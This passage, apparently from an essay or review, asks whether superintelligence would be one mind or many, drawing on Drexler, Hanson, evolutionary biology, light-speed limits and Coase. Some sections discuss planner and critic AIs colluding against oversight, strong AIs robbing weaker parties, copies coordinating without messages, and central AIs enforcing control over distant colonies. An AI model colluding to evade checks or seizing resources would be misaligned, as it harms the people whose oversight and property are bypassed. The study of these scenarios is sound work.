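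Evans and colleagues also think conflict between minds is useful. Some AI models appear to reason better when their chain of thought includes an argument between several points of view (see the section on groups of AI agents). Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives the copies different parts of the problem and lets them disagree before it combines their results. A copy that gets stuck can set up a smaller group of its own.

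The paper also gives advice on the rules that billions of agents would need. Once a model has learned from text, developers shape its behaviour largely through people's ratings of its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for so many agents. They want AI agents to have fixed roles like those in a courtroom, which works whoever the judge is because everyone knows what a judge does. They also want AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit the program a company uses to choose whom to hire.

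### Whether social intelligence has to be plural

"Plural" can describe the kinds of intelligence or the number of minds. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a dispute about kinds, in which some researchers treat intelligence as one universal capacity and others as many capacities that can't be ranked against each other. Desert ants find their way home over featureless ground by tracking how far they have gone and in which direction. The same method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A pluralist about kinds concludes that neither way of navigating is more intelligent.

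Evans and colleagues take a similar view when they call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational". If they are right, it is hard to say what "smarter than a human" means, which is a problem for anyone who predicts a machine at the top of a single scale. But their view doesn't settle whether there would be one mind or many, because one mind could have many different skills, and a million copies of one AI model would be many minds with only one kind of intelligence.

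The claim that thinking is social also does not settle whether there would be one mind or many. The essayist Venkatesh Rao starts from nearly the same premise as Evans and colleagues, and it leads him to take the hive mind seriously. In *Graph Minds*, he complains that people are happy to lose themselves in a crowd when they dance or pray but find the idea of thinking together sinister. He asks how one might make a good Borg, though he accepts that there may be no such thing.

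The history they cite also gives their view mixed support. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But this draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, which are an improvement in the individual. The later steps, writing and bureaucracy, fit their account better, since people invented both without any obvious change in the human brain.

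### Services that do not add up to an agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes an engineering argument for plurality. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a text, designing a bridge or checking the design, and including the development of new services. Together they could match the abilities that people usually attribute to a single superintelligent agent. He calls the case "extraordinarily weak" for assuming, as people who discuss AI safety often do, that such a collection would itself act as one agent if its parts were rational.

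A system can be highly capable without having lasting goals, though a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern can seem to suggest otherwise. It shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that even a program that never does anything meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once, because one choice cannot contradict another. A translation program can draw on enormous knowledge to translate a sentence without having any aim that lasts beyond that sentence.

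A group of rational agents also need not behave rationally as a whole. The previous section described the efficient joint policies that agents could choose if they managed to agree, but game theory has many cases in which rational agents fail to reach any of them. Two shops that would both earn more at high prices may undercut each other until neither earns much. This benefits their customers, and Drexler wants to use the same effect deliberately by having one AI propose a plan and a rival criticise it. He adds that a client can talk to one agent without the other, as a homeowner can ask one builder what is wrong with another's quotation. Treating the two builders as a single agent leaves out this possibility.

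An AI that proposes plans might collude with the AI that critiques them. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that collusion requires the systems to cooperate towards a shared, improper goal, and that designers can disrupt this by giving them opposed roles, different training and limited ways to communicate. His model is the way people already run large projects, where planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose between them, and other teams carry out tasks with fixed budgets. People reached the Moon this way, although nobody understood the whole project.

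Drexler's answer to collusion relies partly on AI systems being trained differently, and this is its weak point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", his name for the scheme) objects that his 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a very wide range of material and then adapt to many tasks. The report left the impression that every task in the economy would get its own model, trained from scratch. If the planner and the critic are the same foundation model with different instructions, they will probably miss many of the same mistakes. Drexler's later essay does allow for models that people copy into thousands of roles, which fairly describes current practice but does not restore the variety in training.

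Drexler also grants that people could combine services into a single agent, and that competition could produce one without anyone intending it, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. Plenty of people would pay for a system that accepted an open-ended task like "Make me as much money as you can, and don't bother me." Drexler has a good argument that superintelligent abilities do not require a superintelligent agent, but whether the world gets one anyway depends on what people build. He says he is laying out options, not making predictions.

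### Many minds under one law

Hanson expects many minds because he expects a competitive economy of brain emulations. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that anyone who paid for more processors could run an emulation faster. He estimates that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and that the economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years or so now. At that speed, an emulation would experience about 83 years in the month between doublings.

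With generations passing so quickly, values could change a great deal within a human lifetime. Hanson does not think this would matter much. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he argues that our neighbours' tastes affect us a little. We benefit if they dislike the beaches we like, because crowds spoil a beach, and if they like the same films, because more viewers can share the cost of making one. But it matters far more that we and they accept the same law as a good enough way to settle disputes. We need not care much what our neighbours want if they get it mainly by trade.

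Hanson applies the same reasoning across generations. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems they created, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson objects that even attempting such a proof would require very strict control over every later generation. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. His post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* recommends letting emulations work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and warns against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

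*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson about values that refer to oneself. If you want pleasure for yourself and I want pleasure for myself, we share a value in some sense, but that helps neither of us. The post adds that an AI that wanted *our* pleasure would be different. A person gains a lot by trading with the world economy, and would gain far more if it wanted above all to please them. Few people would turn that down, so Hanson's preference for law depends on how hard it would be to create such an AI and keep it that way.

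Hanson's position also needs the law to hold when some minds are much stronger than others. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when a strong agent might choose robbery. At first glance, robbery is worthwhile if the value of the property, minus the cost of taking it, is more than the owner would produce with it. Suppose a retired woman owns land worth 100 to an AI, taking it would cost 20, and she would produce goods worth 10 on it. Robbery then looks better, by 80 to 10. But it would also show every other AI that property is no longer safe, and an AI with a lot of property has reason to worry about that. The post describes a partial shift towards Hanson's view from an earlier doubt that law could restrain far more powerful AIs. Hanson admits that everybody else could always agree to break the law against some small group, as we could do to retirees today.

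In Hanson's future, the law protects weak minds because strong minds need it to protect them from one another. This is a reasonable hope while there are several strong minds, but it assumes the plurality we are trying to explain. An agent that could defeat all the others together would not need the courts. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if competition continues without a final winner, which depends partly on how much more efficiently a larger mind can think (see the section on economies of scale).

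### How groups became individuals

Evans and colleagues write that if AI follows the path of the major evolutionary transitions, the result will be plural and social. These transitions are the few times when living things that could reproduce alone combined into something larger. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) list genes that joined into genomes, different kinds of microbes that formed the complex cell, cells that formed bodies, and insects that formed colonies.

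In their account, a group has become a new individual when it meets two conditions. Its members are mutually dependent, meaning they can no longer reproduce outside the group, and they have so little conflict that we can treat the group as pursuing a single purpose. Mitochondria, which release energy from food in our cells, descend from free-living bacteria and now cannot reproduce outside a cell. Honeybee colonies and the colonies of the higher termites also qualify.

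Human societies do not qualify on either count. West and colleagues list them among the groups that have not made the transition, alongside slime moulds and birds that cooperate to raise their young. They also leave out language, because they are concerned with new kinds of individual, not new ways of passing on information. Language, writing and bureaucracy, the steps that Evans and colleagues rely on most, therefore made people much more capable without making them parts of a larger organism. That is good evidence that a group's intelligence can grow while its members stay separate. But in most of the biological transitions that Evans and colleagues invoke, such as the formation of bodies and complex cells, the members lost the ability to live apart.

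Relatedness does much to decide whether a transition happens. Suppose an insect can either help its mother raise *B* extra offspring or have *C* offspring of its own. It shares a fraction *r*<sub>h</sub> of its genes, in the relevant sense, with the offspring it helps to raise, and a fraction *r*<sub>o</sub> with its own. Natural selection favours helping when

*r*<sub>h</sub> · *B* > *r*<sub>o</sub> · *C*

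If the mother mates with one male for life, the helper is as closely related to its full siblings as it would be to its own young, one half in each case. Selection then favours whatever produces the most offspring, which is also best for the group. If every sibling has a different father, *r*<sub>h</sub> falls to a quarter, and selection favours helping only if it produces more than twice as many offspring as breeding would. When helping produces more offspring than breeding, but less than twice as many, it is best for the group but selection doesn't favour it. This conflict doesn't arise among clones, because both fractions are 1.

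West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness, since the members would still have conflicting interests. The evolutionary record fits this well. Permanent many-celled bodies evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, making the whole body a clone. Permanently social insects evolved only from species in which the mother mated for life or reproduced without sex.

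A group can also reduce conflict by suppressing competition inside it. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so thoroughly that a worker gains almost nothing by trying to reproduce. *Melipona* bees suppress competition less well, and 5% to 14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. But West and colleagues think that such policing has rarely started a transition, because the benefit of extra policing tends to level off before the competition is gone.

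Division of labour creates the dependence. Selection favours it when a task becomes more efficient the more effort an individual puts into it, or when two tasks interfere with each other. Some bacteria divide photosynthesis and nitrogen capture between cells because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme needed to capture nitrogen. If specialisation goes far enough, members lose the ability to do anything else. A higher termite queen, for example, can no longer raise her young without workers. Social aphids have little conflict, but a queen can still breed without soldiers, so West and colleagues do not count them as having made the transition.

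### Which AIs would meet the conditions

The philosopher Ellen Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a transition as a change in the level at which natural selection acts. Her definition does not depend on what the individuals are made of, so it can also apply to software. If developers and customers keep or discard one model at a time, selection acts on models, but it will begin to act on teams if they come to keep or discard whole teams of agents.

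Copies of one model are as alike as cloned cells. A cell that dies for the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the same genes live on in its neighbours. Similarly, a copy that shuts down to free a computer for another copy loses nothing that a developer would select for. But identical weights do not guarantee identical aims. If a buyer and a seller each hire a copy of the same model to negotiate, and each copy is loyal to its client, the two copies are opponents. Copies can also be rivals because they share a self-referring value, as when each wants *this* copy to survive. So relatedness removes conflict among AIs only if the copies care about the same outcomes, as Shulman's superorganisms do.

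Suppressing competition might be easier for engineers than for bees. A developer can test, retrain or delete a copy, and can aim directly for complete control, even if the intermediate steps bring no benefit. But it is hard to tell which copies need correcting, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

Today's AI systems are furthest from meeting the remaining condition, mutual dependence. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. The groups mostly gain from working in parallel. The copy that proofreads today could write the report tomorrow, and if nine copies out of ten disappeared, the tenth could still do the work, though more slowly. The copies all need electricity and a data centre, but this doesn't make them one organism, just as a lion's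 need for zebras doesn't make the lion and the zebras one organism. Copies of one AI are therefore a lot like the social aphids, with little conflict and little need of one another. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether specialisation will stay this shallow.

AIs from rival developers are more like different species. Species have merged when they could reproduce only together, as mitochondria and their host cells do. Otherwise they have usually stayed separate and cooperated. Bean plants, for example, feed the bacteria on their roots and give more to those that supply more nitrogen, which keeps the bacteria cooperative without making them part of the plant. Customers treat AI developers in much the same way when they pay for good models and drop bad ones. On the biology alone, then, we should expect rival AIs to trade rather than merge into one individual.

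Animals, however, cannot do what Dai proposed for AIs, which is to jointly build a successor that wants exactly what they agreed on. If unrelated AIs could do this, they might remove the conflict between them in a single step, and the rule that benefits cannot make up for low relatedness would no longer hold. West and colleagues also call many of their ideas tentative and say that nobody has worked out the theory for groups whose members learn from one another, as people do.

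Even if a group met every condition, its members might still think separately. A honeybee colony is one individual by this definition, but each bee has its own brain. Becoming an individual in the biologists' sense is close to goal merging, while fusion would need something more, like the nervous system that joins an animal's cells.

### Arising from many and staying many

Evans and colleagues make a good case that superintelligence will arise from many minds, but the evidence for this does little to show that it will remain many minds. A human brain consists of billions of cells, descended from ancestors that lived alone, yet it usually has one train of thought. Someone who watched the first cells cluster together could have correctly predicted that intelligence would come from large groups of cells without knowing how many minds an animal would have.

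The paper's own example of agents that copy themselves has the same gap. The copies split up, argue and then recombine, and the internal society "collapses when the problem resolves". A million agents might form and become one again within a day. In that case plurality is a method one mind uses, much as a person playing chess against themselves is still one person.

A superintelligence formed from many minds could still be centrally controlled. Genewein and colleagues note that human organisations need layers of managers partly because people exchange information so slowly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and an AI politician to every voter. If the employees were copies of one model and shared one goal, the organisation could be enormous but have little independent judgement. This is compatible with comparing a superintelligence to a city, since a single company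 can own a whole town. Genewein and colleagues think the useful questions are which form of organisation would arise in which situation, and how people could influence that.

The advice Evans and colleagues give is also in tension with their confidence that intelligence will stay plural. They cite the founders of the United States for the principle that power must check power, and they want to build conflict and oversight into the institutions that AI agents will work in. The founders divided power because they expected it to concentrate otherwise. Evans and colleagues complain that fear of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But rules to keep any one system from regulating itself are also policies against concentration, and we would need them less if plurality were almost certain to last.

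Freeman Dyson expected intelligence to stay plural because space has room for cultures to split freely, which could happen without anyone planning it. In *Many Species, One Mind*, his son George adds that many people would find a future of many species and many minds the richest one, with the most insurance against catastrophe. That preference might lead people to protect diversity, but it doesn't by itself make diversity last.

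Kevin Kelly, who reports both Dysons' views, argues that minds inherently want to absorb one another, citing how eagerly people share things on the web. But he also sees a steady increase in the variety of minds, first in animals and now in machines. The web has so far produced both merging and variety, since people who can all talk to one another have formed many groups that disagree.

Distance would help keep minds separate only if it kept them from acting together, and it does not cut off contact. Settlers near Neptune could receive by radio everything published on Earth, about four hours after it appeared. They could share a library and even a set of laws with Earth, but asking a question and getting an answer would take more than eight hours.

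## How distance limits the size of a single mind

Because no signal travels faster than light, settlers near Neptune could hardly share a train of thought with people on Earth, even if they belonged to the same civilisation. Bernal may have meant this when he wrote that spatial considerations favoured many minds. Stapledon avoided the problem by giving his characters telepathy unaffected by distance.

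Suppose a thought needs a signal to cross the whole mind and a reply to come back, all within a time *t*. If the mind has width *w*, the signal and the reply cover a distance of 2*w*. Light covers *ct* in that time, where *c* is its speed, about 300,000 kilometres a second. So 2*w* can be at most *ct*, which gives

*w* ≤ *ct* / 2

Delays inside a human brain range up to about 100 milliseconds, so that is a reasonable value of *t* for a mind that thinks at human speed. Such a mind could be up to 15,000 kilometres wide, slightly more than the Earth's diameter. A mind spread over the Earth's surface would slightly exceed the 100-millisecond limit, because its signals would have to travel around the planet. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, a magazine article, gives the time light needs to circle the Earth as 2/15 of a second. A question sent to the opposite side and its answer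 would together cover the same distance, so they would take 133 milliseconds, or 200 through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower.

A faster mind has to be smaller:

| Speed of thought compared with a person's | Time for one exchange | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km |
| a thousand times faster | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km |
| a million times faster | 100 nanoseconds | 15 m |
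| a billion times faster | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1.5 cm |

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a brain, so it would have to fit inside a city. At a million times human speed, a mind would have to fit inside a house. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that light would then seem to move at about the speed of an airliner. The post says a mind a billion times faster than ours could be the size of a desktop computer, but it overstates the apparent speed of light at that rate by a factor of ten. Under the formula, the mind could be only the size of a hazelnut.

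Trading machines already face a version of this limit. A commenter on the post notes that prices change faster than news of the changes can travel, so machines more than a few kilometres apart cannot usefully exchange information before they trade.

One exchange every 100 milliseconds is also a very loose connection by the brain's standards, since a signal on the fastest nerve fibres could cross the brain and return about 40 times in that period. Light travels 2.5 million times faster than those signals, so a mind with light-speed signals and the brain's delays could be 2.5 million times wider than a brain, or about 375 kilometres. Nobody knows how many exchanges a single thought needs. The 15,000 kilometres in the table is therefore an outer limit, and a mind as tightly connected as ours might be much smaller.

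The formula limits the ratio of width to time, so a mind can be any width if it thinks slowly enough, but a very wide mind would not think much. A mind 100,000 light-years across, about the width of our galaxy, would need 200,000 years for one exchange. It would complete 50,000 exchanges in ten billion years, whereas a person gets through 50,000 moments of 100 milliseconds in 83 minutes.

### Jupiter brains

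A "Jupiter brain" is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet or larger. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what known physics would allow such a computer to do. He measured delay with a ratio:

*S* = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

Sandberg divided the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of its parts takes to do one step. He put the human brain's ratio at about 1, assuming a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres a second and neurons that take about a millisecond per step. Microprocessors in 1999 had ratios of a hundredth or less. He put the internet at about 3, but assumed it was only 1,000 kilometres across. For a network that spans the Earth, the ratio is more than 30.

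Sandberg gave the limit for a mind at human speed as 30,000 kilometres, twice the figure in the table, because he counted a signal in one direction only. His later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives formulas for a signal with and without a reply. With a reply, the greatest radius is *ct*/4, or a width of *ct*/2.

Packing the parts closer together would shorten delays, but heat is the first obstacle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is only 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. But a cubic centimetre that held 10<sup>12</sup> bits and erased each of them 10<sup>15</sup> times a second would give off nearly three million watts and vaporise. Computers can in principle avoid most of this heat with reversible computing,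 which doesn't erase information as it computes, but they would still have to erase some bits to correct errors and to deal with an unpredictable outside world.

A larger computer is harder to cool, because the heat it produces grows with its volume and the heat it can radiate grows only with its surface. If each cubic metre produces *P* watts and the surface can stand a temperature *T*, the greatest radius is

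*R* = 3σ*T*<sup>4</sup> / *P*

where σ is a constant from the physics of radiation, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in standard units. Sandberg's blog post takes 3,600 kelvin as the point at which any molecular material melts. A solid ball of processors that produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre could then be only 29 centimetres in radius. If it produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, it could reach 2 kilometres. Pipes full of coolant would help, but they take up space and so push the parts further apart, which lengthens the delays again.

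Running slowly is the other way to stay cool. Sandberg considers a type of processor whose heat output falls by a factor of 1,000 when it runs at about 3% of full speed. This would let the machine's radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, and the slower machine would do about 30 million times more computing in total. But the region that signals can cross fast enough to keep up with the processors would be only about 32 times wider, so the larger machine would contain some 30,000 times as many such regions. Because of heat, a designer who wants the most thinking would tend to choose a large, slow machine, which is less unified than a small, fast one.

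A shell of solar collectors around the Sun shows the same conflict on a larger scale. Erasing bits takes less energy at low temperatures, so a shell cooled only by its own radiation erases the most bits when it is very large and cold. Sandberg calculates that the best radius is 629 light-hours, which would put the shell at 6 kelvin. Sending a question from one side to the other and getting an answer back would take about 105 days. He rejects the design because of these delays and because it would need far too much material.

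Gravity limits density too. Sandberg estimates that a solid ball of diamond would collapse under its own weight if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, roughly 1.5 times the Earth's. A ball half as dense could have twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take longer to cross it. Denser matter, such as the matter in neutron stars, would shorten the delays, but nobody knows whether it could hold stable structures that compute.

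Physics also sets more general limits on memory and speed. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region with a radius of *R* metres and a mass of *M* kilograms can hold at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> × *M* × *R* bits. Seth Lloyd, whose calculations Sandberg uses, found a much tighter limit of about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits for a kilogram of matter turned into light in a one-litre box. A kilogram of matter can perform at most about 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, however it is arranged.

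The most unified computer in Sandberg's review is a black hole, which would take about as long to change one bit as a signal takes to cross it. A one-kilogram black hole would perform about 10<sup>31</sup> operations on 10<sup>16</sup> bits and evaporate after 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds. Using one as a computer depends on black holes preserving the information that falls into them, which was in dispute when he wrote.

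Sandberg sketches three larger designs. One of them, Zeus, is a diamond ball 9,000 kilometres in radius, with almost twice the mass of the Earth. Its processors are each 0.3 millimetres wide because light travels that far in the picosecond they take for one step. Each processor has about 100 connections, one of them long. Even so, the connections fill almost the entire ball, and the processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick on the surface, like the brain's cortex. Zeus has an *S* of about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup>. In proportion, this is like a neuron waiting more than a year for a signal from the other side of the brain.

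The second design, Uranos, is a swarm of machines that surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance. A signal between two of its distant parts takes 11 minutes on average. Uranos can use most of the Sun's light, so it can erase about 8 × 10<sup>45</sup> bits a second, against 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> for Zeus, which has to stay at 4 kelvin. The third, Chronos, is a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, 100 kilometres in radius. Although it is the smallest of the three, it has by far the largest *S*, 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, because its parts would work at the speed of nuclear reactions. A region of Chronos small enough to stay synchronized would hold only a few bits.

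These designs are rough sketches, and some require technology that may be impossible. But the finding about delay is robust, since it depends only on the speed of light and the speed of the parts. Better hardware generally makes the parts faster, which shrinks the largest region that can work in sync.

### Fast parts under a slow whole

Someone who wants one enormous mind could organise it around the delays. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) notes that a fly reacts fast enough to escape a swatting hand partly because its signals have less distance to travel between its eyes, brain and muscles. A larger mind can have more complex thoughts, but it has them less often. Tegmark expects advanced life to combine speed with complexity by nesting small, fast systems inside large, slow ones and doing each computation as locally as possible. If a one-kilogram computer can do a job, spreading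 the job over a galaxy would add a delay of about 100,000 years to every step.

People already work this way to some extent. Tegmark notes that we can blink to protect an eye within a tenth of a second, but take about a quarter of a second to become aware of what we are seeing. A small circuit closes the eyelid before the rest of the brain can respond. Sandberg adds that the conscious mind often takes credit for actions that lower systems began several hundred milliseconds earlier, so it experiences itself as unified despite the delays. He conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels in the same way, and that its top level would be slow but would seem to itself to be acting in real time.

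One important weakness of the comparison with the blink is that the circuit that closes the eyelid is less than three times faster than conscious perception and cannot think. If a mind the size of the Earth made one exchange every 100 milliseconds and consisted of modules that thought a million times faster than people, each module could do about 28 hours' worth of human thinking while it waited for a reply from the far side. If a mind the size of the galaxy consisted of modules that thought no faster than we do, each would wait 200,000 years for a reply, about 40 times as long as people have had writing. In either mind, a module could form opinions, change its plans and disagree with the rest of the mind before news of any of this reached the rest.

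Whether this would be one mind or many depends partly on what makes a mind conscious. Tegmark bets that a conscious system cannot consist of nearly independent parts, because each part would then have its own experience. He thinks Tononi's Φ, a measure of integration, captures this requirement. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who thinks Tononi's theory is wrong, accepted that integration could be necessary for consciousness and objected only to the claim that it is sufficient.

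But independence depends on the period over which we measure it. If a mind had one half on Earth and the other on a moon of Jupiter, at least half an hour away by radio, the halves would be completely independent over any single minute, because no signal could cross in time, but they could affect each other profoundly over a year. So the pair would count as two minds over a minute and might count as one over a year. Under Tononi's exclusion rule, probably only the fast local minds would be conscious, because the parts within each have many more chances to affect one another. On Sebo's view, the local minds and the slow whole could exist together.

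A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar distinction without a formula. He thinks somebody might build a mind distributed between Earth and Jupiter's moons, but probably not a consciousness, or at least not one that could pass for a person in conversation. He says some theories treat consciousness as essentially a series of steps, so delays between them would slow it down.

The practical difference depends on which decisions the modules leave to the whole. If they act alone on everything urgent and consult only on matters that can wait, the whole resembles a government with good local officials. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. Each army served a single government but could not act on a decision it had not yet heard about.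 A nested mind could avoid such mistakes only by making its fast parts wait, losing the speed that nesting was meant to preserve.

### Losing contact altogether

Signals within a galaxy take a long time but do arrive, whereas distant galaxies eventually lose contact because the space between them is expanding. The distance a signal has to cover grows while it travels, and the expansion is accelerating because of dark energy, an unexplained component that makes up about 70% of the universe. Tegmark compares a signal to somebody chasing a train as it leaves the platform, who will catch it only if they start close enough. Distant galaxies can recede faster than light because relativity limits how fast things move through space, not how fast space itself expands.

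Tegmark estimates that we can see about 200 billion galaxies but could reach at most ten billion, even at the speed of light. A civilisation that had settled a million galaxies would break up over tens of billions of years into thousands of regions that could never contact one another again. The largest would be clusters of about a thousand galaxies held together by gravity. A mind a billion light-years wide would have time for about ten thoughts before it broke up if each thought took one signal crossing the mind, or five if each thought also needed a reply.

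These figures assume that dark energy stays constant, which fitted the measurements available when Tegmark wrote. He stresses that nobody knows what dark energy is. If it faded, the universe's expansion would slow and distant regions might be able to communicate for much longer, but signals would still take as long to cross a given distance.

A civilisation could try to gather its matter into one cluster before it lost contact with the outlying parts. Tegmark describes throwing stars by disturbing the orbits of close groups of three, but he calculates that this could move only a tiny fraction of the mass. Converting outlying galaxies into spacecraft, or into beams of light aimed at the home cluster, might move more. The civilisation could instead turn those galaxies into computers, run them as fast as possible on a hard problem, and have them send the answers home while signals could still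 get through.

Wormholes, hypothetical short cuts between distant parts of space, would remove the limit. Sandberg says that a system connected by wormholes could spread across the universe and still have short internal delays. But wormholes would need matter with negative energy density to hold them open, and nobody knows whether they can exist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, speculates that there are ways round the speed of light and argues that intelligence would find them if there are, but that argument is not evidence that they exist.

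### Copies that act alike without talking

Separate minds could still behave as one agent if they reliably made the same choices. Two copies of a program that get the same input produce the same output, however far apart they are. If a civilisation sent identical copies of one mind to two stars a thousand light-years apart, each could predict what the other will do by asking what it would do in the other's position. They could keep the same laws, leave the same kinds of planet untouched and start a joint project in the same year without exchanging a message.

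Thinking alike is a handicap when the copies need to do different things. If there are two unexplored stars and each copy has one ship, both may pick the same star. They can prevent this by numbering themselves and the stars before they part and agreeing that each will take the star with its own number. This only works for problems they foresee, and they would not foresee all of them.

They also learn different things. If the first copy finds that a common type of reactor is unsafe, it will stop building them, while the second copy, which wants the same outcomes, keeps building them. Neither can then predict what the other will do from what it would do itself. They can still coordinate on joint projects by acting only on information that has had time to reach both of them. At a thousand light-years, this means each must ignore everything it has discovered in the past thousand years when working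 on those projects. The faster the copies learn, the more they lose by coordinating this way.

Besides disagreeing about facts, the copies can drift apart in their goals. Random damage is the easiest cause to prevent. Sandberg shows that the chance of heat flipping a stored bit falls exponentially as the energy needed to flip it rises. A colony can also keep many records of its original goals and compare them.

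Learning is harder to guard against, because whatever a neural network learns may also change its goals. Copies in one building can stay identical by averaging their changes, but copies a thousand light-years apart would receive each other's changes a thousand years late. By then, the networks might have become too different for averaging to work.

A goal also doesn't settle every case. A copy whose aim is to protect all persons may find a world of clever animals and have to decide whether they are persons. Another copy with the same goal, which never meets such animals, may decide a different hard case in a way that conflicts with that decision, and each can sincerely claim to have kept the original goal.

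Competition would also push colonies' goals toward expansion. The volume that settlers can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so Tegmark calculates that settling 1% faster brings about 3% more galaxies. A colony that came to care slightly more about expansion would end up with more territory and more descendants than other colonies that started with the same goals.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that slow communication has always made groups diverge. When messages took months to cross a continent, words and beliefs changed much faster than the changes could spread, and one language became many. Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and the post suggests that cultures have begun to converge. Minds a million times faster than ours would be back in conditions like those before the telegraph, because a message across the internet would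 seem to take a day or two. At that speed, the eight hours Earth must wait for a reply from Neptune would seem like 900 years. The post concludes that at a billion times human speed, a strong singleton or even a global government would be unlikely or impossible.

That conclusion is too strong because, as commenters objected, an AI can slow down or pause until the reply comes, and it need not get bored while it waits. Languages are also a poor guide to machines, because a machine can keep an exact copy of its original goals, while nobody ever had an exact copy of Proto-Indo-European to compare their speech with. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* raises the question of how much delay a society can take before it breaks up. It notes that poor communications helped to break up the Roman Empire, but acknowledges that the comparison may not carry over. The argument works better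 for competing minds, since one that pauses to consult a distant partner gives its faster rivals time to act.

To prevent drift, a distant colony could bring a saved state and repeatedly replace its copies from that state, as Shulman's superorganisms do, but an overseer in the colony would have to do the replacing. If the overseer drifted, the centre would find out only after a signal had crossed the distance between them, and its response would take at least as long to arrive.

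Tegmark suggests a more brutal method, in which a central AI posts a guard near each colony that is too simple to learn. The guard might check only that the colony has delivered the calculations or mathematical proofs it owes. If it hasn't, the guard would destroy the whole region by dropping matter onto a white dwarf, the dense remains of a dead star, that the centre had left on the brink of exploding. Because the guard could not learn, it would stay loyal, but it also could not tell a rebellion from a sensible response to an emergency. It would enforce the centre's authority over the colony without giving the colony the centre's goals. Tegmark also thinks distant regions might cooperate willingly, since a centre could offer answers that took enormous effort to compute, and information would be almost the only thing worth sending so far.

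## Whether economies of scale favour one large mind

Light can circle the Earth in a fraction of a second, so signal delay would not stop one company from running the whole world economy. Companies stop growing well before they reach that size because of the cost of running them. If similar costs apply to AI systems, they may limit the size of a mind long before the speed of light does.

### Why firms stop growing

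Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as running itself through prices. If weavers earn more in one town than in another, some of them move without being ordered to. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) pointed out that a workman who moves between departments of a firm does so because somebody told him to. Firms plan on a small scale what the market supposedly does without planning, and Coase asked why a market economy has firms at all.

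His answer was that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract would save some of this trouble, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what they will want in a year. An employment contract avoids this problem because it states only the limits within which the employer may give orders. For example, a bakery with its own driver can decide each morning where the van goes.

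Coase then asked why a firm doesn't take on every transaction. According to AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *The nature of the firm*, he thought that overheads rise as a firm grows and that an overwhelmed manager makes more mistakes in allocating resources. A firm therefore stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market.

Suppose a furniture maker can either buy in jobs such as sawing, varnishing and delivery or do them itself. Buying in a job wastes $1,000 a year on searching and contracts. The first job the firm takes over costs $100 a year to manage, the second $200, the third $300, and so on, because each one stretches the owner's attention further. The firm stops at the tenth job, which costs the same either way. If the market costs *m* for each job and managing the *n*th job costs *c* × *n*, the firm stops at

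*n* = *m* / *c*

If AI made management ten times cheaper, the firm could take on 100 jobs. But if AI also made searching and contracting ten times cheaper, the firm would stop at ten, as before. It could grow without limit only if the cost of managing each extra job levelled off below the cost of using the market.

### Conflicting interests, reports and attention

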